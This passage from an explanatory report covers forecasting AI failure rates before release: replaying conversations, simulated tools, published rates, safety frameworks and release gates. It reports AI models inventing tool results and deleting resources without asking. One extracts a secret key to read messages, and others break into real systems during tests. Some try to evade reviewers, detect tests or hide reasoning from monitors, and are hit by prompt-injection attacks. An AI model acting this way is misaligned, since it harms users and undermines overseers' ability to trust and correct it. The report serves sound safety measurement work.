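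The test itself can also be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study forecasting partly because importance sampling and multilevel splitting cause many failures by design. A thousand runs of the altered agent would cause about 500 leaks, compared with probably none for the original. Anthropic's models have already broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were not supposed to reach those systems. The developer would have to use invented customers and an email system with no outside connection, both realistic enough for the agent to behave as it would at work. It would also have to keep the altered agent from being stolen or released by mistake.

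## Does replaying real conversations predict failure rates?

The invented agent's customers have given its developer millions of realistic tasks. Before releasing an update, the developer could give some of last month's tasks to the new version and count how often it fails. OpenAI does this with its chat models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

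### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. For each message, it keeps only the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply to each prefix.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of categories, then finalises the instructions a grading model will use to recognise each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 20 in 100,000 for harassment, OpenAI expects about the same rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on the model's real conversations.

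The same grader has to be used before and after release, because a stricter one would find more failures after release even if the model behaved exactly as forecast. But using the same grader hides its mistakes. If it misses half of all harassment, the forecast and measured rates will both be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Each replay covers only the model's next turn, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

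### How the forecasts were tested

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations from ChatGPT business accounts, conversations in other companies' software and conversations with attached files. These are probably the closest to the hypothetical agent's work. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

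The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. The results below include those corrections.

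Two simpler methods served as baselines. The first uses difficult prompts, which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. The second assumes each rate will match the previous model's.

### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The difficult prompts cover nine of the 11 harmful-content categories. The rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over the three releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%).

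Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism. None of the models had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Deployment simulation got all three extremism changes right, but on very little evidence. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 in 100,000, up from a simulated 0.8 for GPT-5.2. Each simulation had about 200,000 replies, so the difference is roughly one flagged reply. Without extremism, deployment simulation got nine out of ten changes right and the difficult prompts got seven, so the simulation's advantage is much smaller.

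### Were the forecast rates accurate?

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these examples show (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
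| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had done a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low. A developer with a limit of 20 in 100,000 would have released the model because the forecast was well below the limit, but the actual rate would have exceeded the limit by three-quarters.

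Overall, deployment simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends heavily on common behaviours, and the poor forecast for untrue facts cancelled out the large gain from predicting the rise in false tool results.

Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation was a better predictor than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the previous rate is by definition a poor forecast for every category in the first group and a fairly good one for every category in the second. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

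Even so, replay can help a developer see before release that an update is more dangerous, which a forecast that always repeats the old rate cannot do. For example, replay predicted that false tool results would roughly triple.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have given nearly the same rates as real use. The simulated rates differed by more than that, and this gap explained most of the largest errors. Without the gap, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

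This is encouraging, because a developer can fix a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. Changes in what users ask still matter. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Using the most recent conversations might therefore help, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the cause of the variation is uncertain.

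OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. To predict changes, OpenAI compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out. This comparison predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. If it tested 20 categories this way, about two would seem to change even if none had.

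When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but could not fairly check them because it had since changed its simulation and measurements too much. A developer should keep the old measurements running until it has checked its forecasts. Otherwise it will not learn how far to trust the next one.

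### Finding new kinds of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulation would have revealed it before release. It was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so we can't infer much from this one case about how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed they would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. If the invented agent's users send four messages per task, or 40 million a month, an unknown failure just below that rate could happen more than 1,100 times a month.

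### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that infers it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers. Researchers call this inference *evaluation awareness*. It can make a test misleading no matter how many prompts the test contains, because the failures appear only after release.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, their term for any reasoning about how it was being graded or monitored.

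| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The gap is very large, partly because the traditional tests included mathematics competition questions and coding exercises, which are easy to recognise from their format. When the separate copy misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

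These replays were also the easiest kind to make realistic, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the candidate model continues conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference. The figures show that replays can avoid the obvious signs of a test, but not how much GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when it noticed those signs.

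### Replaying an agent's work

The developer of the invented agent could not safely replay last month's tasks with live tools. The new version might send customers the same emails again, or leak real records during the test. Rebuilding every customer's files and accounts as they were at the time would be safer but is usually impractical.

OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools instead. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

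- the original record of the task, so that it could repeat a response if the agent issued the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

The record of the original conversation is useful partly because it includes failures such as dropped connections, which often lead to misaligned behaviour. It helps less when the new model takes very different steps from the old one.

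To test realism, the researchers showed a judging model the real and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

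This is good evidence that a developer can simulate coding work, but weaker evidence that a developer can simulate the invented agent's work, which depends on other companies' records and on people who answer emails. Williams and colleagues used only tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code. An office task may have no comparable record of every relevant file and permission at the time.

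### Two later forecasts for coding agents

OpenAI has used simulated tools to compare later models and rated their actions by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it cleared out three others without asking. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is encouraging, but the simulation was not a pure forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

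The newer model did better in the next comparison, a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

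This improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the monitor could have missed some of Astra's failures. OpenAI identifies misaligned behaviour by examining the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The AI publication Transformer points out that this makes it hard to know whether Astra is safe or just detected the test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction in level 3 flags was still about 57%. That is reassuring, but the exclusion misses cases in which a model detected the test without mentioning it.

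OpenAI gives more weight to a direct comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated work for the original 42.6% of the time. Metagaming was also about as common in the simulation as in real use. But a more capable model may notice flaws in a simulation that an older judge misses, so the developer has to repeat these checks for each new model.

Neither model received a level 4 flag. Assuming the monitor would have caught every case, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of about 1 in 18,000 from the 54,218 clean tasks. At that rate, the invented agent would take part in more than 500 such plans a month.

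### Replays without private data

Outside auditors cannot see a developer's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

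Replaying conversations more than two years old predicts failure rates surprisingly well, but the method works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that its errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor of the hypothetical agent would need a public collection of office tasks with tools and records, but customers have good reason not to share such material.

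Auditors usually cannot see the model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned behaviour. The resulting ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with artificial conversations, on 53 of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models that appeared in both. Petri targets high-stakes misbehaviour, so the agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about severe failures too.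 Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both rankings may mostly measure common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. A developer should not use such a ranking as evidence about leaks until someone has ruled out this explanation.

### The rarest failure a replay can measure

OpenAI's stated floor of one failure in 200,000 messages matches the number of conversations it sampled from each of the three earlier models, so a failure at that rate would appear about once in each sample. Doubling the sample only halves the floor. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

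The forecast also has a minimum that depends on the number of replies, because the researchers add half a failure to each count so that no forecast is zero. If 200,000 replies contain no failures, the forecast is one in 400,000, however safe the model is. For the invented agent's 40 million messages a month, that would mean 100 leaks a month, while its limit allows an average of one every 20 months.

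That limit works out to one failure in 800 million messages, 4,000 times rarer than OpenAI's floor. Replaying old tasks makes the test more realistic, but the developer would still need roughly 600 million tasks without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations more likely to cause failures and then correcting for that choice, as in importance sampling. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new tool if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

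The developer can learn more from replays by measuring the errors that come before a leak. The invented agent's model tries to send a record to the wrong person in one of every 10,000 tasks, so a replay of one million tasks, about three days of traffic, would contain around 100 such errors. If an update doubled the error rate, the replay would contain around 200, and the developer would see the difference before release without exposing any records. At ten cents a task, the replay would cost $100,000. The developer would still have to show separately that the permission check and monitor stop the errors.

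## What limits do AI developers set and publish?

Developers now publish many numbers about how their models misbehave, but very few of these numbers would lead them to stop a release. For example, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, but it did not promise to withhold the model if the forecast had been 20 or 50 in 100,000.

A *measured rate* is how often a failure happened in a test or in use, such as one leak per million tasks for the invented agent. A *blocking limit* is a failure rate above which the developer will not release a system. For example, the agent's developer might promise to withhold any version that leaks more than once per million tasks. A *risk statement* is a judgement that the remaining danger is acceptable, usually in words such as "very low". If the developer says only that leaks are rare enough to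 go ahead, a customer cannot check whether the next version meets the same standard.

### Leaks and destructive actions

The published rate closest to the invented agent's problem is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic used software to review records of the model's use inside the company and found unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002% of completions (individual model outputs). Typically, the model had put confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open, to show it to an Anthropic employee. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in these cases and has since added software to reduce them.

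A rate of 0.0002% is one in 500,000, so a billion completions could include up to 2,000 such transfers. If each of the invented agent's tool calls takes one completion, it generates 200 million completions a month and could expose data up to 400 times a month. The agent's limit is 0.05 leaks a month, 8,000 times lower.

That comparison is too harsh, because the agent's limit applies after its safeguards have acted. If the permission check and monitor miss only one error in 20,000, then 400 errors a month would lead to 0.02 leaks a month, which is within the limit. A rate for the model alone therefore doesn't show whether a product built on it is safe enough. The rate also comes from use by Anthropic staff, whose work probably differs from that of the agent's customers.

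Anthropic gives the rate as a ceiling, without reporting the number of transfers or completions. Both one transfer in 600,000 completions and 150 in 100 million would fit under that ceiling, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 8 in a million for the first and 1.7 in a million for the second.

Reporting only an upper limit on a rate can also hide trends. Less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions included attempts to get round restrictions, for example by searching for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted actions in pursuit of users' tasks in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even if the two cards count the same behaviours, the true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold from one model to the next.

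The measured rate of destructive actions depends mostly on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on Anthropic's main test, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In another test, where the models continued coding sessions whose earlier steps were already written, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time and Opus 4.6 40–48% of the time. Mythos Preview's rate was therefore about a tenth of Opus 4.6's on the first test but only about half on the second. Both tests concentrate on situations where a destructive action is likely, so these percentages don't predict how often customers will lose data.

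The rate was also high in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of those runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from about 10% to 36%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off.

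Anthropic's earlier search of 481 million transcripts did not cover this incident, and most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A customer who saw only that search and the four break-ins it found would have a much more favourable impression of how these models behave with access to real systems.

OpenAI tends to publish comparisons between models. For example, it describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deletions that lose data. This helps someone choose between the two, but it doesn't show how often Astra takes such actions, which could still be often even after a large improvement. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. As a rough estimate, the invented agent would at that rate do something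 its users strongly objected to about 6,300 times a month.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a market analysis, adds that Astra never tried to circumvent the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, while Sol tried 5% of the time. Astra's result is more reassuring the more opportunities it had. A model with Sol's rate would have a 36% chance of making no attempts in 20 opportunities, but almost no chance of making none in 1,000.

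| Model | Behaviour | Published or implied rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unauthorised data transfer | Under 0.0002% | Completion in internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attempt to get round restrictions | Under 0.01% | Completion in internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attempt to get round network restrictions | About 0.05% | Training episode |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious unwanted action | About 0.06% | Replayed coding task |
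| Claude Mythos Preview | Destructive action | 0.8% | Trial in Anthropic's main test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action with real effects | 21% | Run of one cybersecurity test |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, mostly because the developers counted different things and looked in different places. The figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the models.

### Prompt injection

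Success rates for prompt injection are among the more informative published numbers, because Anthropic reports them by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat summarises the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

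These figures also show why a developer should not calculate the risk of repeated attacks from the risk of one. If every attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, which is more than the measured rate after 200 attempts. Assuming independence overstates the danger here, presumably because some attacks work readily and others hardly ever do, however often the attacker repeats them.

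Safeguards reduced the success rate at 200 attempts by only about a quarter. A customer who let the invented agent operate a computer this way would have to assume a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. The coding result is far better, but if the 200 attempts were independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would still be 1.5% per attempt.

### Numbers in company frameworks

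A company's limits that would block a release should appear in its safety framework, which sets out what would make it add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared versions of five companies' frameworks published between April and September 2025. Only xAI's framework set numerical limits on how often a model may misbehave.

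xAI's framework of August 2025 has two such limits. On an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. On MASK, a public test that pressures models to lie, it must be dishonest less than half the time. xAI uses the second limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

Both limits are weak. If a model had an independent 4.9% chance of answering each restricted question, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI does not tie either number to a specific route to harm or to specific safeguards, so it is hard to say what either limit protects against. Unlike with most frameworks, though, an outsider with access to the tests could check whether xAI had kept its promise.

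The other four companies define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. Anthropic listed capabilities related to weapons and to automating AI research, and admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It has since moved to a third version of its policy and revised both thresholds. OpenAI has a "High" level for capabilities that would make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and a "Critical" level for those that would create new routes. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" describe how much help a model could give someone trying to cause severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI attach rough numbers to their highest levels for AI research, but these measure the pace of AI progress, not how often something goes wrong.

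OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity is one of the more precise. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction alone. Still, careful experts could disagree about whether a model qualifies if it succeeds once in 50 attempts, or against four systems out of ten.

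In 2025, Meta said it would stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which arguably excused any model whose help was available elsewhere. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, replaces this test with whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test seems stricter, because a model can contribute substantially without being the only source of help, but it is no easier to measure.

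Meta also does not apply a fixed set of tests to every model, because it expects the appropriate tests to change as capabilities do. This is reasonable, but it rules out a fixed pass mark. Instead, the company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, require more safeguards or ask for more testing.

None of these frameworks sets a maximum rate for data leaks, actions beyond an agent's permissions or irreversible deletions. They also don't set a success rate for prompt injection above which the company would withhold an agent. If the companies use such limits internally, they have not disclosed them in these frameworks.

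### When the judgement is in words

Without limits that would block a release, developers base release decisions on risk statements. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Mythos Preview, acting on its own, would contribute to serious later harm, and concludes that it is "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the model's system card, Anthropic argues that the model's value, especially for defending against cyberattacks, justifies risks that seem manageable. It also urges customers not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

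This is more candid than many companies would be, and the advice to customers is practical. But one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand a year, and another might take it to mean one in a million.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into separate claims, which makes it easier to examine. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the new models' particular training, and the alignment assessment. Individually, each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

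Four kinds of evidence can together justify moving from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% chance of danger, and each kind of evidence is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the four are independent, the chance of danger falls to 1.2%. If all four would be misleading for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, they count as little more than one piece of evidence and the chance is nearer 25%. The invented agent's two safeguards raise the same problem, and a verbal scale makes it harder to see how much independence the assessor has assumed.

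Verbal judgements can also change gradually without crossing a threshold that outsiders could have identified in advance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card from November, agrees with the company that misalignment risk remains "low". In April the term was "very low". Both judgements could be reasonable, since the newer models are more capable, but it is unclear which word would have prevented a release.

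Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biological weapons. Anthropic's graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No expert team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged from these results that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered it. Without a stated trigger, nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have judged 20 or 40 days differently.

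### SaferAI's grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

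Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Even a combination of the best practices would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting limits, compared with 75% on governance. They suggest that the gap exists because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, which supports that explanation but does not excuse companies for failing to state how much risk they tolerate.

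Who makes the decision matters more when no numerical limit constrains it. Only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

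Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria follow SaferAI's own framework, so a company loses marks if it deliberately chooses capability thresholds over risk thresholds. The low scores for risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, because a company could have earned marks there by describing its limit precisely in words.

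### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring real limits. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to the AI Act, includes a commitment on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must also explain how the thresholds guide their decisions and why the approach ensures safety, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail.

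The Code doesn't supply the numbers. A company might argue that a capability test score is measurable enough to meet the requirement, so the requirement need not produce a maximum failure rate. The demand for a safety margin is still valuable, because if a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 20, a developer that takes the margin seriously cannot approve a model whose forecast is just below the threshold.

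Developers of models with systemic risk must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. They can demonstrate compliance by signing, and those that don't sign must demonstrate it another way. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines for breaches from August 2026.

California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers use inside the company as well as public releases. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

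Enforcing companies' own promises gives them a reason to make promises too vague to be proved broken. If the invented agent's developer published a limit of 5 leaks per billion tasks and then measured 50, a regulator could easily show that it had broken its promise. If the developer had promised only to keep leaks "acceptably rare", it could dispute the meaning of that phrase for years. A regulator that wants numerical limits therefore probably has to require them, as the EU has begun to do.

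### Gates for agents

Engineers who build products on these models usually have their own release gates, sets of tests that a new version must pass before it goes to customers. Each gate has a definite pass mark and blocks any version that misses it. The pass mark applies only to test results, and the failure rate in use may be very different.

One measure for such gates is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in every one of k repeated trials. The researchers who built τ-bench, the customer-service test, introduced it because customers need an agent that works every time. If the agent succeeds with probability s in each independent trial,

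pass^k = s^k.

To calculate pass^5 for a set of tasks, the developer estimates the chance that the agent succeeds on all five attempts at each task, then averages across tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can have different scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^5 of 90%. The second agent is easier to use safely because the developer can find the tasks it fails and withhold them.

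To estimate pass^k from n trials of a task with c successes, the developer calculates the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure:

estimate = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With nine successes in ten trials and k = 5, this is 126 ÷ 252, or one half, because the single failure falls into half of the possible groups.

Requiring five successes out of five sounds strict, but five clean trials are very weak evidence that an agent is safe:

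| True failure rate per trial | Chance of five clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9995% |

After five trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.) An agent that leaked a customer's records in one attempt out of ten would pass all five trials more than half the time.

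Repeating the trials on more tasks tightens the bound, but possibly by less than the same number of independent trials would. If the developer runs 200 tasks five times each without a failure, the bound is 0.3% if all 1,000 trials are independent. If a task that passes once will always pass, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 1.5%, as it would be for 200 trials. Pass^k is a good way to find agents that behave erratically, but using it for the invented agent's leak limit would require a k of about 600 million.

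### Choosing a pass mark

The developer of the invented agent might consider three gates for a set of safety tests. It could require a 95% pass rate and roll back to the previous version if an update falls below that rate. It could require that no test ends in an authority breach, meaning an action beyond the agent's permissions. Or it could focus on high-risk tests and require that fewer than 0.1% of them end in catastrophe.

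The 95% rule allows 50 failures in 1,000 tests, which is tolerable for clumsy refusals or misfiled invoices but indefensible for leaks. Rolling back works well when restoring the old version stops the harm, so this gate suits the minor tier and should not cover the others.

With 1,000 tests, the other two gates are equally strict, because one catastrophe is exactly 0.1%, so "fewer than 0.1%" means none. With 10,000 tests, the 0.1% rule allows up to nine catastrophes, while the zero-breach rule still allows no breaches.

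Under the zero-breach rule, a developer eager to release could improve its chances of passing by testing less. An agent that exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of passing a gate of 1,000 tests, but only a 37% chance of passing one of 10,000. Fixing the number of tests along with the rule would remove this incentive. A gate of "no breaches in 10,000 tests" is a much better commitment than "100% compliance" because a customer can work out from it that the bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

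The 0.1% rule is also less strict than it sounds. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, so 1,000 is not enough. Even a true rate of 0.1% could be far too high. If one in 1,000 of the agent's tasks were as dangerous as those in the test, and it handled 10,000 of these dangerous tasks a month, a 0.1% failure rate would produce ten catastrophes a month, 200 times the number of leaks that its limit allows.

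A pre-deployment check with a clear pass mark is better than no check, but leading developers do not always set a clear pass mark. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check before the model could act as an agent inside the company. A team ran about a dozen assessments, including a replay of a week of real coding prompts and attempts to make the model steal its own parameters. The team then made a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing the model to be used as an agent. Anthropic described the check as a coarse "go/no-go" decision and did not publish a numerical pass mark.

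The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when employees used the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons, including that the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts, and that a 24-hour window encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. A stricter pass mark would not have caught behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools its employees use.

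## What should happen after release, and when a failure occurs?

Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 24-hour check, but its most concerning behaviours appeared only once employees were using it. Other developers should expect similar surprises. In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system more users or more permissions in steps as evidence accumulates, so that an unexpected failure does less harm. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily inside the company and offered it to certain customers, but did not make it generally available.

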